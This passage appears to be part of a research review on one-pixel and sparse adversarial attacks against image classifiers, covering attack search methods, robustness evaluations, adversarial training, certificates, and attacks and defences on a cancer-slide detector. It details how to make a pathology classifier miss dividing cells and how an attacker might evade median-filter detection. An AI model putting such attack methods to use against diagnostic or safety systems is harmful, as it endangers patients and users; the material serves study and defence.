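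The two networks' similar rates, 33.1% and 31.3%, are also weak evidence that receptive fields determine the rate. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if receptive fields determined the rate, two very different networks should give different rates. Vargas and Su expected similar rates only from networks with similar architectures, which LeNet and ResNet don't have.

Another explanation is that adjacent pixels in natural pictures usually have similar colours and show the same part of an object, while a random pixel may show something else. The starting colour could also matter. Vargas and Su write that they changed the second pixel by the same amount, but their search stores a new colour, not an amount. If the program reused that colour, the change would have been nearly the same on an adjacent pixel but often quite different on a random one.

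The receptive-field idea could be tested by moving the pixel two, three or more steps and recording where the success rate drops. If the idea is right, the drop should come farther out in networks with larger filters. The same test on a network without convolutions would show how much of the effect comes from the pictures alone.

Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, mapped harmful positions more completely, using much simpler pictures. Each picture was a black-and-white drawing of a line through the centre, and the network had to decide whether the line's angle was between 0 and 40 degrees. The researchers trained 75 small convolutional networks on every picture their drawing method could produce, until the networks labelled all of them correctly. The researchers then flipped each pixel of every picture, one at a time. The largest set had 10,998 pictures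 of 80 by 80 pixels, which meant about 70 million flips for each network.

Every network had some harmful flips, but only in pictures where the line's angle was close to 0 or 40 degrees, the borders between the two classes. The harmful positions formed regular regions, mostly in the blank background away from the line. This supports the finding that harmful positions cluster, and shows that a harmful pixel can be one that a person would not look at. But the maps combine many pictures, and the researchers did not compare the regions with the networks' receptive fields.

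The share of harmful flips also fell as the pictures grew, although the task and the basic network design stayed the same. Some of this fall may occur simply because a fixed number of harmful pixels makes up a smaller share of a larger picture.

### The conflicting-saliency hypothesis

A saliency map shows how strongly the network's output responds to each part of the picture. Vargas and Su also suggested that the altered pixel might mislead the network by disturbing this map, so that the output responds less to the parts that identify the object. They compared this to a magician's misdirection.

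The study did not test this idea. Vargas and Su noted that propagation maps and saliency maps look similar, but left the relationship between them as an open question. A propagation map follows one actual change forward through the network, while a saliency map works backward from a class score to estimate how that score would respond to small changes anywhere in the picture.

A test would also have to avoid a circular result. Once the label changes from "cat" to "dog", the saliency map for the winning class becomes a map for "dog", so it would look different whatever caused the error. A fairer test would follow the map for "cat" throughout and compare changes that fool the network with equally large changes to the same picture that don't. If the map shifted just as much in both cases, the hypothesis would explain little.

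### What a linear network would predict

Morshed and colleagues make the more common claim that a one-pixel change has a greater effect when the pixel has high saliency in the clean picture. In a perfectly linear network, this would follow from the definition of saliency, and one can calculate how salient the pixel would have to be.

Take the gradient of the margin with respect to all 3,072 input numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture. Let G be the sum of its absolute values, and let S be the part of that sum that belongs to one pixel's three colour values. The best attack of each kind then has this effect:

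- Shifting every number by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by ε × G.
- Moving one pixel's three values across their full range lowers the margin by S.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation on the first calculation. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of w, shifting every input by ε can change the output by ε × n × w, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. The paper's fast attack computes the gradient once and shifts every input in the direction the gradient indicates. On CIFAR-10, this gave one convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%, which suggests that the linear approximation is good enough for many small changes made together.

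Changing one pixel matches the effect of shifting the whole picture by 8/255 if S = (8/255) × G, so the pixel must hold about 3.1% of the total absolute gradient. The average pixel holds 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, so this pixel needs about 32 times the average share. Even this assumes that all three colour values can change by their full range. Su and colleagues changed them by about half that range on average on CIFAR-10, and with changes of that size the pixel would need 5.5% to 6.5% of the gradient, or 56 to 67 times the average.

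But the attacker's pixel only has to remove the margin, not match the effect of an 8/255 shift. If ε is the smallest shift of every pixel that would change the classification, the margin equals ε × G, where G is the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. A pixel that can cross its full range can then change the classification alone if its share of G is larger than ε.

| Smallest shift of the whole picture that breaks it | Share of the gradient one pixel needs | Multiple of the average share, 32×32 | Multiple of the average share, 224×224 |
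|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 4 | 197 |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 16 | 787 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 32 | 1,574 |

A pixel with four times the average share of the gradient need not be rare, so even a perfectly linear network could have many one-pixel adversarial examples among small images classified by a narrow margin. On larger images, the gradient would have to be far more concentrated in single pixels for a one-pixel attack to work.

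Su and colleagues suggested that the accumulation of small changes might not be needed to explain adversarial examples. But their result doesn't count against linearity, because a linear network can also fail when one pixel changes. They did not report the gradient at the pixels changed in their successful attacks, which would be needed to check whether the linear calculation accounts for those successes.

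Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples and is their primary cause. One-pixel success rates alone can't confirm or refute that.

Another objection to the linear explanation, noted in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), is that it conflicts with experiments in which linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. The paper also describes a rival explanation based on the geometry of high-dimensional space when distance is measured by L0 size, the number of changed elements.

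### How far the gradient can be trusted

In a real network, the margin may fall steeply as a pixel starts to brighten and then level off, in which case the gradient at the clean picture greatly overestimates the effect of the full change. The margin may also stay flat at first and then drop sharply, and that later drop doesn't show up in the gradient at the clean picture.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit on this error for a single pixel:

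|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λ × C / 2

C is the number of colour channels, usually 3. As the pixel's colour changes, its gradient changes by at most a constant λ times the distance the colour has moved. Added up over the whole colour change, this makes the predicted drop in the margin wrong by at most λ/2 times the squared length of the change. Each of the three colour values moves by at most 1, so the squared length is at most 3 and the error is at most 1.5λ. The predicted drop must therefore be larger than 1.5λ to guarantee that changing the pixel lowers the margin. If λ is the same for two pixels, their predicted drops must differ by more than 3λ to guarantee that the pixel with the larger predicted drop lowers the margin more.

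The same reasoning suggests why gradients can work well for attacks on whole pictures but be poor guides to single pixels. On a 32 by 32 picture, shifting every value by 8/255 and changing one pixel from black to white have almost the same Euclidean length. If the gradient changed equally quickly in every direction, both would have an error limit of about 1.5λ. But the predicted drop for the whole picture is 32 times as large as for an average pixel, so an error that hardly matters for the whole picture could be larger than the predicted drop for a single pixel.

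The researchers did not estimate λ, and the bound assumes a smoother function than most image networks compute, because the networks' gradients can jump where a unit switches on or off. The researchers therefore measured the error directly. At set points during searches that could change several pixels, they tried each remaining pixel at the extreme colour indicated by the gradient and compared the actual change in margin with the predicted change.

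| Networks, after about 1,000 search steps | Correlation between predicted and actual change in margin |
|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist faint changes | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| One standard CIFAR-10 network | −0.09 |
| Two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 |
| Five ImageNet networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.28 means a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for about 8% of the variation in the actual changes. The predictions were almost useless on the standard CIFAR-10 network, which is closest to the ones Su and colleagues attacked.

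Average effects can be more useful than the correlations suggest. On one of the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top 0.1% of pixels, in effect the single most promising pixel in each picture, was predicted to lower the margin by 0.461 on average and actually lowered it by 0.072. That is less than a sixth of the predicted drop, but changing pixels outside the top 0.1% raised the margin slightly on average. On two robust ImageNet networks, changing even the top 0.1% of pixels raised the margin on average, which worked against the attacker.

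The gradient also helps somewhat in choosing the colour. Setting each channel to its lowest or highest value gives eight extreme colours. The colour picked using the gradient was the most harmful of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The researchers took all these measurements partway through a search, when the pictures had already been altered. In the ImageNet searches, 50 pixels had already changed. They also measured only pictures on which the search had not yet succeeded, which excludes the easiest targets, and the search had probably already used many of the best pixels. Both factors could make the gradient look less useful than it is at the start of a one-pixel attack.

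The same paper contains some evidence for this. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, moves that followed the gradient improved the attack 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random moves after about 100 steps, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as often after about 1,000. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the advantage fell from 1.8 times to none. The moves swapped pixels and used the gradient for both position and colour, so these results can't show how well saliency alone would pick the first pixel.

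High saliency can therefore be a reasonable guide to which pixels to try first, at least on some networks, but it does not reliably predict how much a full change of colour will affect the output, and changing a low-saliency pixel may still cause a misclassification. Researchers could test this directly on CIFAR-10. Trying all eight extreme colours on each of the 1,024 pixels takes 8,192 evaluations per picture, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that Su and colleagues needed for an average successful attack. Comparing the results with the gradient of the clean picture would show how often the most salient pixel is also the most harmful one to change.

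## Larger images and newer models: what tests up to 2026 show

Researchers have hardly measured whether a pixel that fools one network also fools another. Much more often, they have rerun the attack on each network, and it usually works. In a large evaluation from 2026, changing ten pixels made an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel almost every image, and changing fifty did nearly the same to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Networks trained specifically to resist few-pixel attacks were much more accurate under attack. All these tests allowed at least three pixels to change, so they don't give a success rate for one-pixel attacks.

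### Does the same altered picture fool a second network?

Su and colleagues did not test this, and Morshed and colleagues still list it as an open question in their review, which covers work up to February 2026.

The closest evidence comes from attacks that change more of the picture. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested large models and found that untargeted adversarial examples that transfer are easy to find. Targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen label on a second network, but many more did when the researchers built each example against several networks at once. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) claims a "high transfer success rate" for pictures with a limited number of changed pixels, but its main CIFAR-10 tests allowed 20 pixels, so it is much weaker evidence about one-pixel attacks.

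A transfer test for single pixels would need a control, because some pictures are so fragile that almost any change causes a misclassification. When Vargas and Su moved a successful change to a random pixel of the same picture, it still worked 3.1% of the time on ResNet. A transfer rate of a few per cent might therefore mean only that the same pictures are fragile for both networks, not that the networks share a weak spot. The rate also depends on when the search stops. On the original CIFAR-10 images, Su and colleagues stopped as soon as the wrong class scored highest, which leaves pictures that barely fool the first network and may easily fail to fool a second. A search that continued further, or that attacked several networks together, would probably give higher transfer rates.

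### Why the tests moved to twenty or fifty pixels

A one-pixel attack is a poor way to compare networks if it fails on most pictures, as it did on AlexNet, where its success rate was 16.04%. If too many pixels can change, every network fails. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows how quickly accuracy falls between these extremes. Under an ensemble of three attacks, a standard CIFAR-10 network still labelled 20.6% of pictures correctly when three pixels could change, 5.7% with five and 0.1% with ten. A network trained to resist faint changes to the whole picture still labelled 44.3% correctly with five pixels, 23.6% with ten, 6.3% with twenty and 0.7% with thirty. The difference between the two networks is clear at ten pixels, but at thirty they would look equally weak.

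Changing fifty pixels in a 224 by 224 picture is far from equivalent to changing one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, even though the share of pixels is about the same. The fifty changes can add up to remove the margin, which a single pixel has to remove alone.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the move to more pixels. An attack that limits only the number of pixels often leaves visible changes, so later researchers allowed more pixels and controlled how strongly each one changed. That explains one branch of the research, including the 2018 follow-up by Su and colleagues, but not the 20- and 50-pixel budgets in the robustness tests below, which still let every chosen pixel take any colour.

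### A learned order for trying single pixels

Researchers also kept working on the one-pixel attack itself, mostly to reduce the number of queries. OPPSLA (one-pixel program synthesis) tries eight extreme colours at each pixel, which makes 401,408 candidates for a 224 by 224 picture. It learns a small program that sets the order in which candidates are tried. It finds this program with a random search based on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which makes small changes to the program and occasionally accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck.

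If the search would eventually try every candidate, the order affects only how soon it finds a harmful pixel, not whether it finds one. The search also misses any pixel that does harm only at an intermediate colour. Morshed and colleagues list OPPSLA as three times faster than the attacks compared with it and credit it with "high transferability". This doesn't necessarily mean that the altered pictures also fool other networks, because an ordering program can be useful on a second network even if a different pixel works there.

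### Two ways to choose many pixels

Trying every combination of 20 pixels is impossible, so the standard tests use two kinds of search, one with the gradient and one without it.

Sparse random search, or Sparse-RS, begins with a random set of k pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels and queries the network. It keeps the new set only if the loss falls, which means the image is closer to being misclassified. In the 2026 tests of robust networks, it began by swapping 80% of the set at a time and repeatedly halved that share, so late in the search it replaced only one or two pixels.

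Keeping only improvements makes an enormous difference. Suppose a 1,024-pixel picture has 50 helpful pixels, the attacker may change 20, and the label flips once ten of those are helpful. If the set already holds j helpful pixels, a random swap improves it with probability

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The first factor is the chance of dropping an unhelpful pixel and the second is the chance of adding a helpful one. Starting with no helpful pixels, the first improvement takes about 20 swaps on average and the tenth about 45, for a total of 300 across all ten. A blind search that accepts every swap would succeed on at most about one step in 70 million. This advantage disappears with a single pixel, because in this model the pixel either flips the label or doesn't, so there is no partial progress to keep.

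Sparse projected gradient descent, or sPGD, is the white-box alternative. Zhong and Liu write the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m

where p holds a possible colour change for every pixel, m is 1 for the k pixels that change and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The attack can't adjust a zero or a one gradually, so it gives every pixel a continuous score and sets m to 1 for the k highest. Each step then works as follows:

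1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered picture.
2. Move the colour changes in p one step in the direction the gradient indicates.
3. Raise or lower the pixel scores along the gradient.
4. Select the k highest-scoring pixels again.

This search can stall. If k is 2 and three pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6, raising the last score to 0.8 doesn't change the picture, because the same two pixels stay selected. When the selection has stayed the same for three steps, the program draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu use two versions of the colour update. The projected version adjusts only the selected pixels, while the unprojected one adjusts all of them, so a pixel may already have a harmful colour when it is selected.

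Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs both versions of sPGD and then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 steps, and counts a picture as broken if any of the three attacks breaks it. To save time, each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break.

### The 2026 evaluation

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares these attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The attacks could change five or ten pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 network, 20 on the other CIFAR-10 networks, which were all trained for robustness, and 20, 50 or 100 on the ImageNet networks. Counting the standard network once for each budget gives 13 CIFAR-10 configurations. The researchers used 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures per network and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, none of which they had used to tune their own attack.

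That attack is gradient-guided random search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the loss falls, but it uses the gradient to propose the swaps. It chooses pixels to add with probability proportional to exp(z/4), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's gradient-based score exceeds the average. A pixel with z = 3 is about twice as likely to be tried as an average one. GRS follows the gradient more closely when choosing pixels to remove, because the gradient was often much better at identifying pixels that had stopped contributing. It uses exp(z) for these, which makes a pixel with z = 3 about 20 times as likely to be tried as an average one. GRS also sets each new pixel to the extreme colour the gradient suggests, and it doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap or run short of untried pixels.

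The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The figures cover all the test pictures, including those the network mislabelled even before an attack.

| Network | Pixels allowed | Better sPGD version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five trained with an L-infinity limit | 20 | 8.7–10.0% | 5.8–16.3% | 5.2–8.9% | 3.1–8.5% |
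| CIFAR-10, four trained with an L2 limit | 20 | 5.8–15.4% | 10.9–18.2% | 4.7–13.7% | 6.4–11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse adversarial training (sAT) | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparse training variant (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, three robust convolutional networks | 50 | 5.3–10.6% | 6.5–9.5% | 4.2–7.6% | 4.0–7.7% |
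| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT) | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Training against faint changes helped on CIFAR-10 but did little for the convolutional networks on ImageNet. When sAA changed 20 pixels, the standard ResNet-50 kept 17.6% accuracy, and the three robust convolutional networks kept 11.4%, 16.9% and 19.1%. Training a network to resist faint changes therefore doesn't ensure that it resists a few strong ones. These figures may hide a small benefit, because robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

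GreedyPixel, which changes pixels in order of their saliency in the clean picture, did badly. When it was limited to the five most salient pixels of each picture, the standard CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 61.1%, ten times its accuracy under GRS. This is some of the best evidence that the most salient pixels are often not the most harmful ones. It doesn't show how often saliency would find a single pixel that is enough to fool the network, because the attack changed several pixels one after another.

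### When one attack overstates robustness

The two networks with sparse adversarial training show that testing with only one attack can be misleading. Depending on the version, sPGD left them with 75% to 84% accuracy, which would make them look very robust. Sparse-RS reduced their accuracy to 35% and 61%. Zhong and Liu had found almost the same gap on the full CIFAR-10 test set, so the choice of pictures does not explain it.

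During training, the networks had learned to resist sPGD specifically. Their gradients no longer led to harmful pixels and even tended to rank them in the wrong order, but a random search could still find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and an attack that accepts every gradient step has no protection against it.

Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers made GRS accept every proposed swap, robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.2% on sTRADES and by 9 to 24 percentage points on other networks. The paper does not explain why GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, even though the gradient looked misleading in every measurement of a single swap.

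Random search can also make a model look more robust than it is. With 100 changed pixels, Sparse-RS left the ImageNet transformer at 34.0% accuracy, while sPGD reduced it to 15.8%. With 50,176 pixels to choose from, random search wastes many queries on pixels that the gradient could have helped rule out.

An ensemble of attacks such as sAA guards against both errors, but it still fails on some pictures that another attack can get misclassified. In 2025, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* described sAA as the most powerful sparse attack. Over the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations in the 2026 evaluation, GRS fooled the classifiers on 455 pictures where sAA failed, and sAA fooled them on 263 where GRS failed. In 17 of the 18 main comparisons, GRS was stronger than sAA or within one percentage point of it. Robust accuracies measured with sAA alone are therefore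 probably too high.

### Training against few-pixel changes

Filters and detectors try to catch an altered pixel before it reaches the classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier instead. For every batch of training pictures, a program first looks for harmful perturbations and then adjusts the network's weights θ to label the altered pictures correctly:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest loss that a perturbation of at most k pixels can cause ]

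The inner search runs again for every batch, so it has to be fast. In sparse adversarial training (sAT), Zhong and Liu use only 20 steps of sPGD and choose one of its two versions at random for each batch. They also allow more changed pixels in training than in the later test; the networks in the 2026 evaluation, for example, were trained with 120 and tested with 20. A variant called sTRADES also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered pictures.

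sTRADES gave the better result. Its network labelled 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 93.9% for a standard network in the same tests. With 20 changed pixels, sAA reduced the standard network to 0.0% and the sTRADES network to 61.7%. The sAT network had a clean accuracy of 84.5% and fell to 36.2%.

Networks trained against a weak search only appear robust. Zhong and Liu tested a network trained against PGD₀, an older attack that takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps the changes to only the k pixels allowed. The network's robust accuracy was 61.1% under PGD₀ but only 4.5% under sAA. Similar failures occur when researchers speed up training by replacing the repeated search with a single step. The network can learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to stronger attacks, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

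### What a certificate can guarantee

Attacks can only reveal weaknesses in a network, whereas a certificate proves that no change within the budget can alter the label. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published one certification method for few-pixel changes, randomized ablation, in 2020.

This method classifies many copies of a picture, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and chooses the class with the most votes. If each copy shows 75 of 1,024 pixels, any given pixel appears in 7.3% of the copies, so changing it can affect at most 7.3% of the votes. In the worst case, all of those votes move from the true class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 14.6 percentage points. If the lead is larger than that, no single-pixel change can alter the result.

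For k changed pixels, the share of copies that show at least one of them is

1 − C(N − k, h) / C(N, h)

where N is the number of pixels, h is the number each copy shows, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With h = 75 and k = 20, this comes to about 78%, so the attacker could overturn even a unanimous vote. Nine pixels is the most this setting can cover. To guarantee anything against 20, each copy could show at most 34 pixels, and the network would have to recognise the object from about 3% of the picture.

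Such certificates are therefore much easier to obtain for one pixel than for twenty. The guarantee applies to the voting system, not the original network. It is also statistical, because in practice the program counts the votes of a random sample of copies.

### Vision transformers and image–language models

Most of these results concern convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across the tokens. Image–language models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures. To classify a picture, they compare it with a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the best match.

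Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised one-pixel results for vision transformers or for the part of CLIP that processes images. They rightly add that this is a gap in the evidence, not a sign that newer models are safer. But their search could easily have missed relevant work. It required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack" in the title, abstract or keywords, which would exclude studies that call the same kind of attack "sparse". They also report removing 3,647 duplicates from 3,929 records, which left 282. Google Scholar alone had supplied 3,113 records, so if these were all duplicates, each remaining paper would have had to appear there about 11 times on average. The filter therefore probably removed many records that were not duplicates. They also could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that passed the first screening.

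One study their search terms would miss is by Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024), in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*. They attacked four image–language models and two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, using 100 correctly classified pictures for each model. They extended the differential evolution attack of Su and colleagues to 4, 9 and 16 pixels and allowed 30,000 queries. The pixels could be scattered or had to form a line or a square. Four pixels of a 224 by 224 picture are about 0.008% of it, one-twelfth of the share that one pixel has in a CIFAR-10 picture. (The paper gives that last share as 10.24%, but it is about 0.1%.)

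| Model | Type | Accuracy without attack | Best targeted success, 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | Image–language, convolutional | 54.4% | 74% |
| CLIP | Image–language, transformer | 56.0% | 68% |
| GroupViT | Image–language, transformer | 31.9% | Over 55% |
| AltCLIP | Image–language, transformer | 69.9% | About 50% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary classifier, convolutional | 80.9% | Up to 45% |
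| VAN | Ordinary classifier, convolutional | 80.2% | About 25% |

The targeted attack succeeded on half of the pictures tested on CLIP by changing four pixels. Untargeted attacks had higher success rates, and a square of 16 pixels changed ALIGN's label on 99% of pictures. Random colours in randomly placed squares succeeded on 85% of pictures on ALIGN with the same number of queries, so the attacker had little need for a clever search.

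Botocan and colleagues suspect that the image–language models are weaker because they were never trained on the fixed set of ImageNet classes. A simpler explanation, suggested by these models' lower accuracy, is that their margins are thinner even on pictures they label correctly. That can't fully explain the results, because GroupViT had by far the lowest accuracy and still resisted better than CLIP. With 100 pictures per model, however, small differences in the ranking may be chance. Comparing models on pictures with equal margins would show whether image–language models have a weakness apart from thin margins.

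The study also proposes that scattered pixels work well on transformers because they disturb more tokens. The tested version of CLIP divides a picture into 49 patches, so four scattered pixels can reach four patches, while a two-by-two square usually falls within one. Scattered pixels succeeded more often on CLIP, at 50% against 33% for the square. But they also worked best on ResNet-50 and VAN, which have no tokens, so the freedom to place each pixel separately may explain much of the advantage.

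The only transformer in the 2026 evaluation, XCiT, seems to show the opposite. After 50 pixel changes, it still classified 26.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 4.0% to 7.7% for the robust convolutional networks. However, XCiT had been trained to resist faint changes, and the evaluation included no standard transformer for comparison. On CIFAR-10, its lead over convolutional networks with similar training was only a few percentage points.

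## Tumour slides: attacking, detecting and repairing a single pixel

Classifiers increasingly help screen tissue samples for cancer. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at JAMK University of Applied Sciences in Finland tested one-pixel attacks on such a classifier. Changing one pixel made it miss signs of cell division in about 64% of the image patches they attacked, but almost never made it label normal tissue as abnormal. Most of the harmful pixels were bright yellow, which makes them easy to detect or remove. Few tests of these defences have included an attacker who knows about them.

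### Hiding dividing cells and inventing them

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020), Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues attacked an open-source breast-cancer detector from IBM. The detector takes a patch of 64 by 64 pixels from a digitised microscope slide and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the patch is to show mitosis (cell division). Many dividing cells suggest a fast-growing tumour. To "hide a tumour" means to push a patch's score below 0.5, and to "invent" one means to push it above.

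The patches came from TUPAC16, a contest dataset of 500 slides. The researchers used only clear cases, with scores of at least 0.9 for mitosis and at most 0.1 for normal tissue. They treated the detector as a black box, sending it images through a web interface and reading only the score. They used differential evolution to choose the pixel, with 200 candidates and up to 100 generations.

Morshed and colleagues, like the original paper, give a success rate of 91% for hiding mitosis (3,407 of 3,749 attacks). This rate leaves out another 1,594 attacks in which the search stopped after the first 200 candidates because their scores hardly differed. Korpihalkola and colleagues regarded those attacks as failures. Including them lowers the success rate to 64% (3,407 of 5,343 patches).

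Making the classifier detect mitosis in normal patches was far harder. The search stopped immediately on 80,520 of 80,725 normal patches. For the other 205, the paper reports that 173 ended with a score above 0.5 and that the median final score was 0.31, which can't both be true. Perhaps 173 is the number that stayed below 0.5. Either way, the attack succeeded on at most 0.2% of the normal patches.

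### Why the pixels were easy to see, and a version that hides them

The search rewarded only changes in the score and did not penalise garish colours. In 2,214 of the attacks that hid mitosis, the new pixel was pure yellow, with red and green at their maximum and blue at zero. Such a pixel stands out on a reddish slide, where it often sits inside a dark cell.

In 2021, Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, added a penalty for conspicuous colours. To hide mitosis, the search now had to minimise

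cost = 0.6 × g + 0.4 × h

where g is the mitosis score and h measures how far the new pixel's colour is from the average of its eight neighbours:

h = √[ ((r − r̄)² + (g′ − ḡ)² + (b − b̄)²) / 3 ]

Here r, g′ and b are the new red, green and blue values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the barred letters are the averages of the neighbouring pixels. To make the classifier detect mitosis where there was none, the researchers replaced g with 1 − g and used weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

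| | Patches attacked | Score crossed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding mitosis, any colour | 5,343 | 64% |
| Hiding mitosis, colour penalty | 1,771 | Between 10% and 20% |
| Inventing mitosis, any colour | 80,725 | At most 0.2% |
| Inventing mitosis, colour penalty | 2,849 | None; highest score 0.43 |

The most successful pixels for hiding mitosis were now brown, with red and green around 100 and blue near zero. That is a darker version of the same yellow, so the detector seems to be sensitive to this hue. The attempts to make the detector falsely report mitosis mostly placed a black pixel beside other dark ones.

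The penalty alone probably doesn't explain why hiding worked so much less often. Even in completely black surroundings, a yellow pixel adds only 0.33 to the value the search minimises. If the pixel lowers the mitosis score from 0.96 to 0.14, which is typical of the 3,749 earlier attacks, it also reduces that value by 0.49. A yellow pixel should therefore have scored better than no change. But the search started with colours within 50 steps of the surroundings and ran for at most 20 generations, so it may seldom have reached yellow. A longer search might do better, though with more visible pixels.

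Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that the network recognises mitosis by large dark blobs, which one pixel can't create. The distance between a patch's starting score and 0.5 probably matters too. In the colour-penalty study, the median patch with mitosis started at 0.98 and the median normal patch at 0.00001, which is about three times as far from 0.5 in log-odds. The attack moved the two medians by similar amounts, 1.1 and roughly 1.4, but the median normal patch would need a shift of 11.5 to be classified as mitosis. However, one in ten attacks meant to hide mitosis lowered the score to about 0.12 or less, a drop of at least 4.2 in log-odds, so the shorter distance to 0.5 is not the whole explanation.

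Both studies attacked the same detector, and there is less evidence about other detectors. Morshed and colleagues list a test in which blacking out one pixel lowered a medical classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%.

### Removing an outlier with a median filter

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3×3 block around it. Suppose an attacker has changed the centre of this greyscale block to white:

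| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 95 | 97 |
| 90 | **255** | 94 |
| 93 | 96 | 91 |

In order, the values are 90, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97 and 255. The middle value is 94, so the filter replaces 255 with 94 and the white dot disappears. Averaging would give 111 and spread part of the dot into the neighbouring pixels. On a colour slide, the filter treats red, green and blue separately.

An attacker who knows about the filter can still do very little in a smooth block like this one. Whatever value the centre takes, the median stays between the fourth and fifth of the other eight values, which are 93 and 94. The filter protects edges less well. If four neighbours are near 60 and four near 190, the attacker can set the filtered value anywhere between 60 and 190 by changing the centre pixel. An attacker who can change five pixels in a block controls its median completely, so the filter offers little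 protection against a cluster of changed pixels.

The filter removes small real details as well as attacked pixels. A bright speck of 2×2 pixels fills at most four of the nine pixels in any block, so one pass removes it. A line one pixel wide fills only three and also disappears. A 3×3 speck loses only its corners. This would be a serious problem on mammograms, where tiny calcium deposits can be an early sign of cancer. Dividing cells on these slides are dark blobs many pixels across, so they should survive better. None of the defence studies discussed here measured how many calcium deposits remain after filtering.

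Other ways of cleaning up a picture work less well against a single changed pixel. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the picture. Replacing 200 of a patch's 4,096 pixels would give only about a 5% chance of replacing the altered one, so nearly all the protection would have to come from the smoothing.

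### Comparing predictions before and after smoothing

A filter can also help detect attacks. The system classifies the original picture and a filtered copy, and flags the picture if the two scores differ too much. If a patch scores 0.10 for mitosis before filtering and 0.95 after it, some small detail that the filter removed was probably lowering the score. Feature squeezing uses this method, simplifying pictures by smoothing them and by reducing the number of colour levels.

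The smoothing matters most against a one-pixel attack, because cutting 256 colour levels to eight doesn't change a pure yellow pixel, whose channel values are all 0 or 255.

Su and colleagues accepted that such detectors could catch their attack. They noted that earlier researchers had reported high detection rates with smoothing and colour reduction, and they did not expect a one-pixel attack to resist these methods significantly better than other sparse attacks. They saw this as a trade-off for an attack that is simple and needs few resources. But they pointed out that the effect on ordinary accuracy was not fully understood, and that the system has to process and classify every picture again, which could be too slow for security cameras or self-driving cars. A pathology laboratory can more easily spare the extra time.

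Su and colleagues also cited work showing that small modifications to an attack can evade many such defences. Against feature squeezing, an attacker could search for a pixel that changes the classifier's answer both with and without the median filter, perhaps on an edge, where the filter lets more of the change through. The attacker would need a new score to optimise but could keep the same search method. The attack would probably succeed less often, because fewer pixels would change both answers.

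### An autoencoder that looks for unfamiliar pixels

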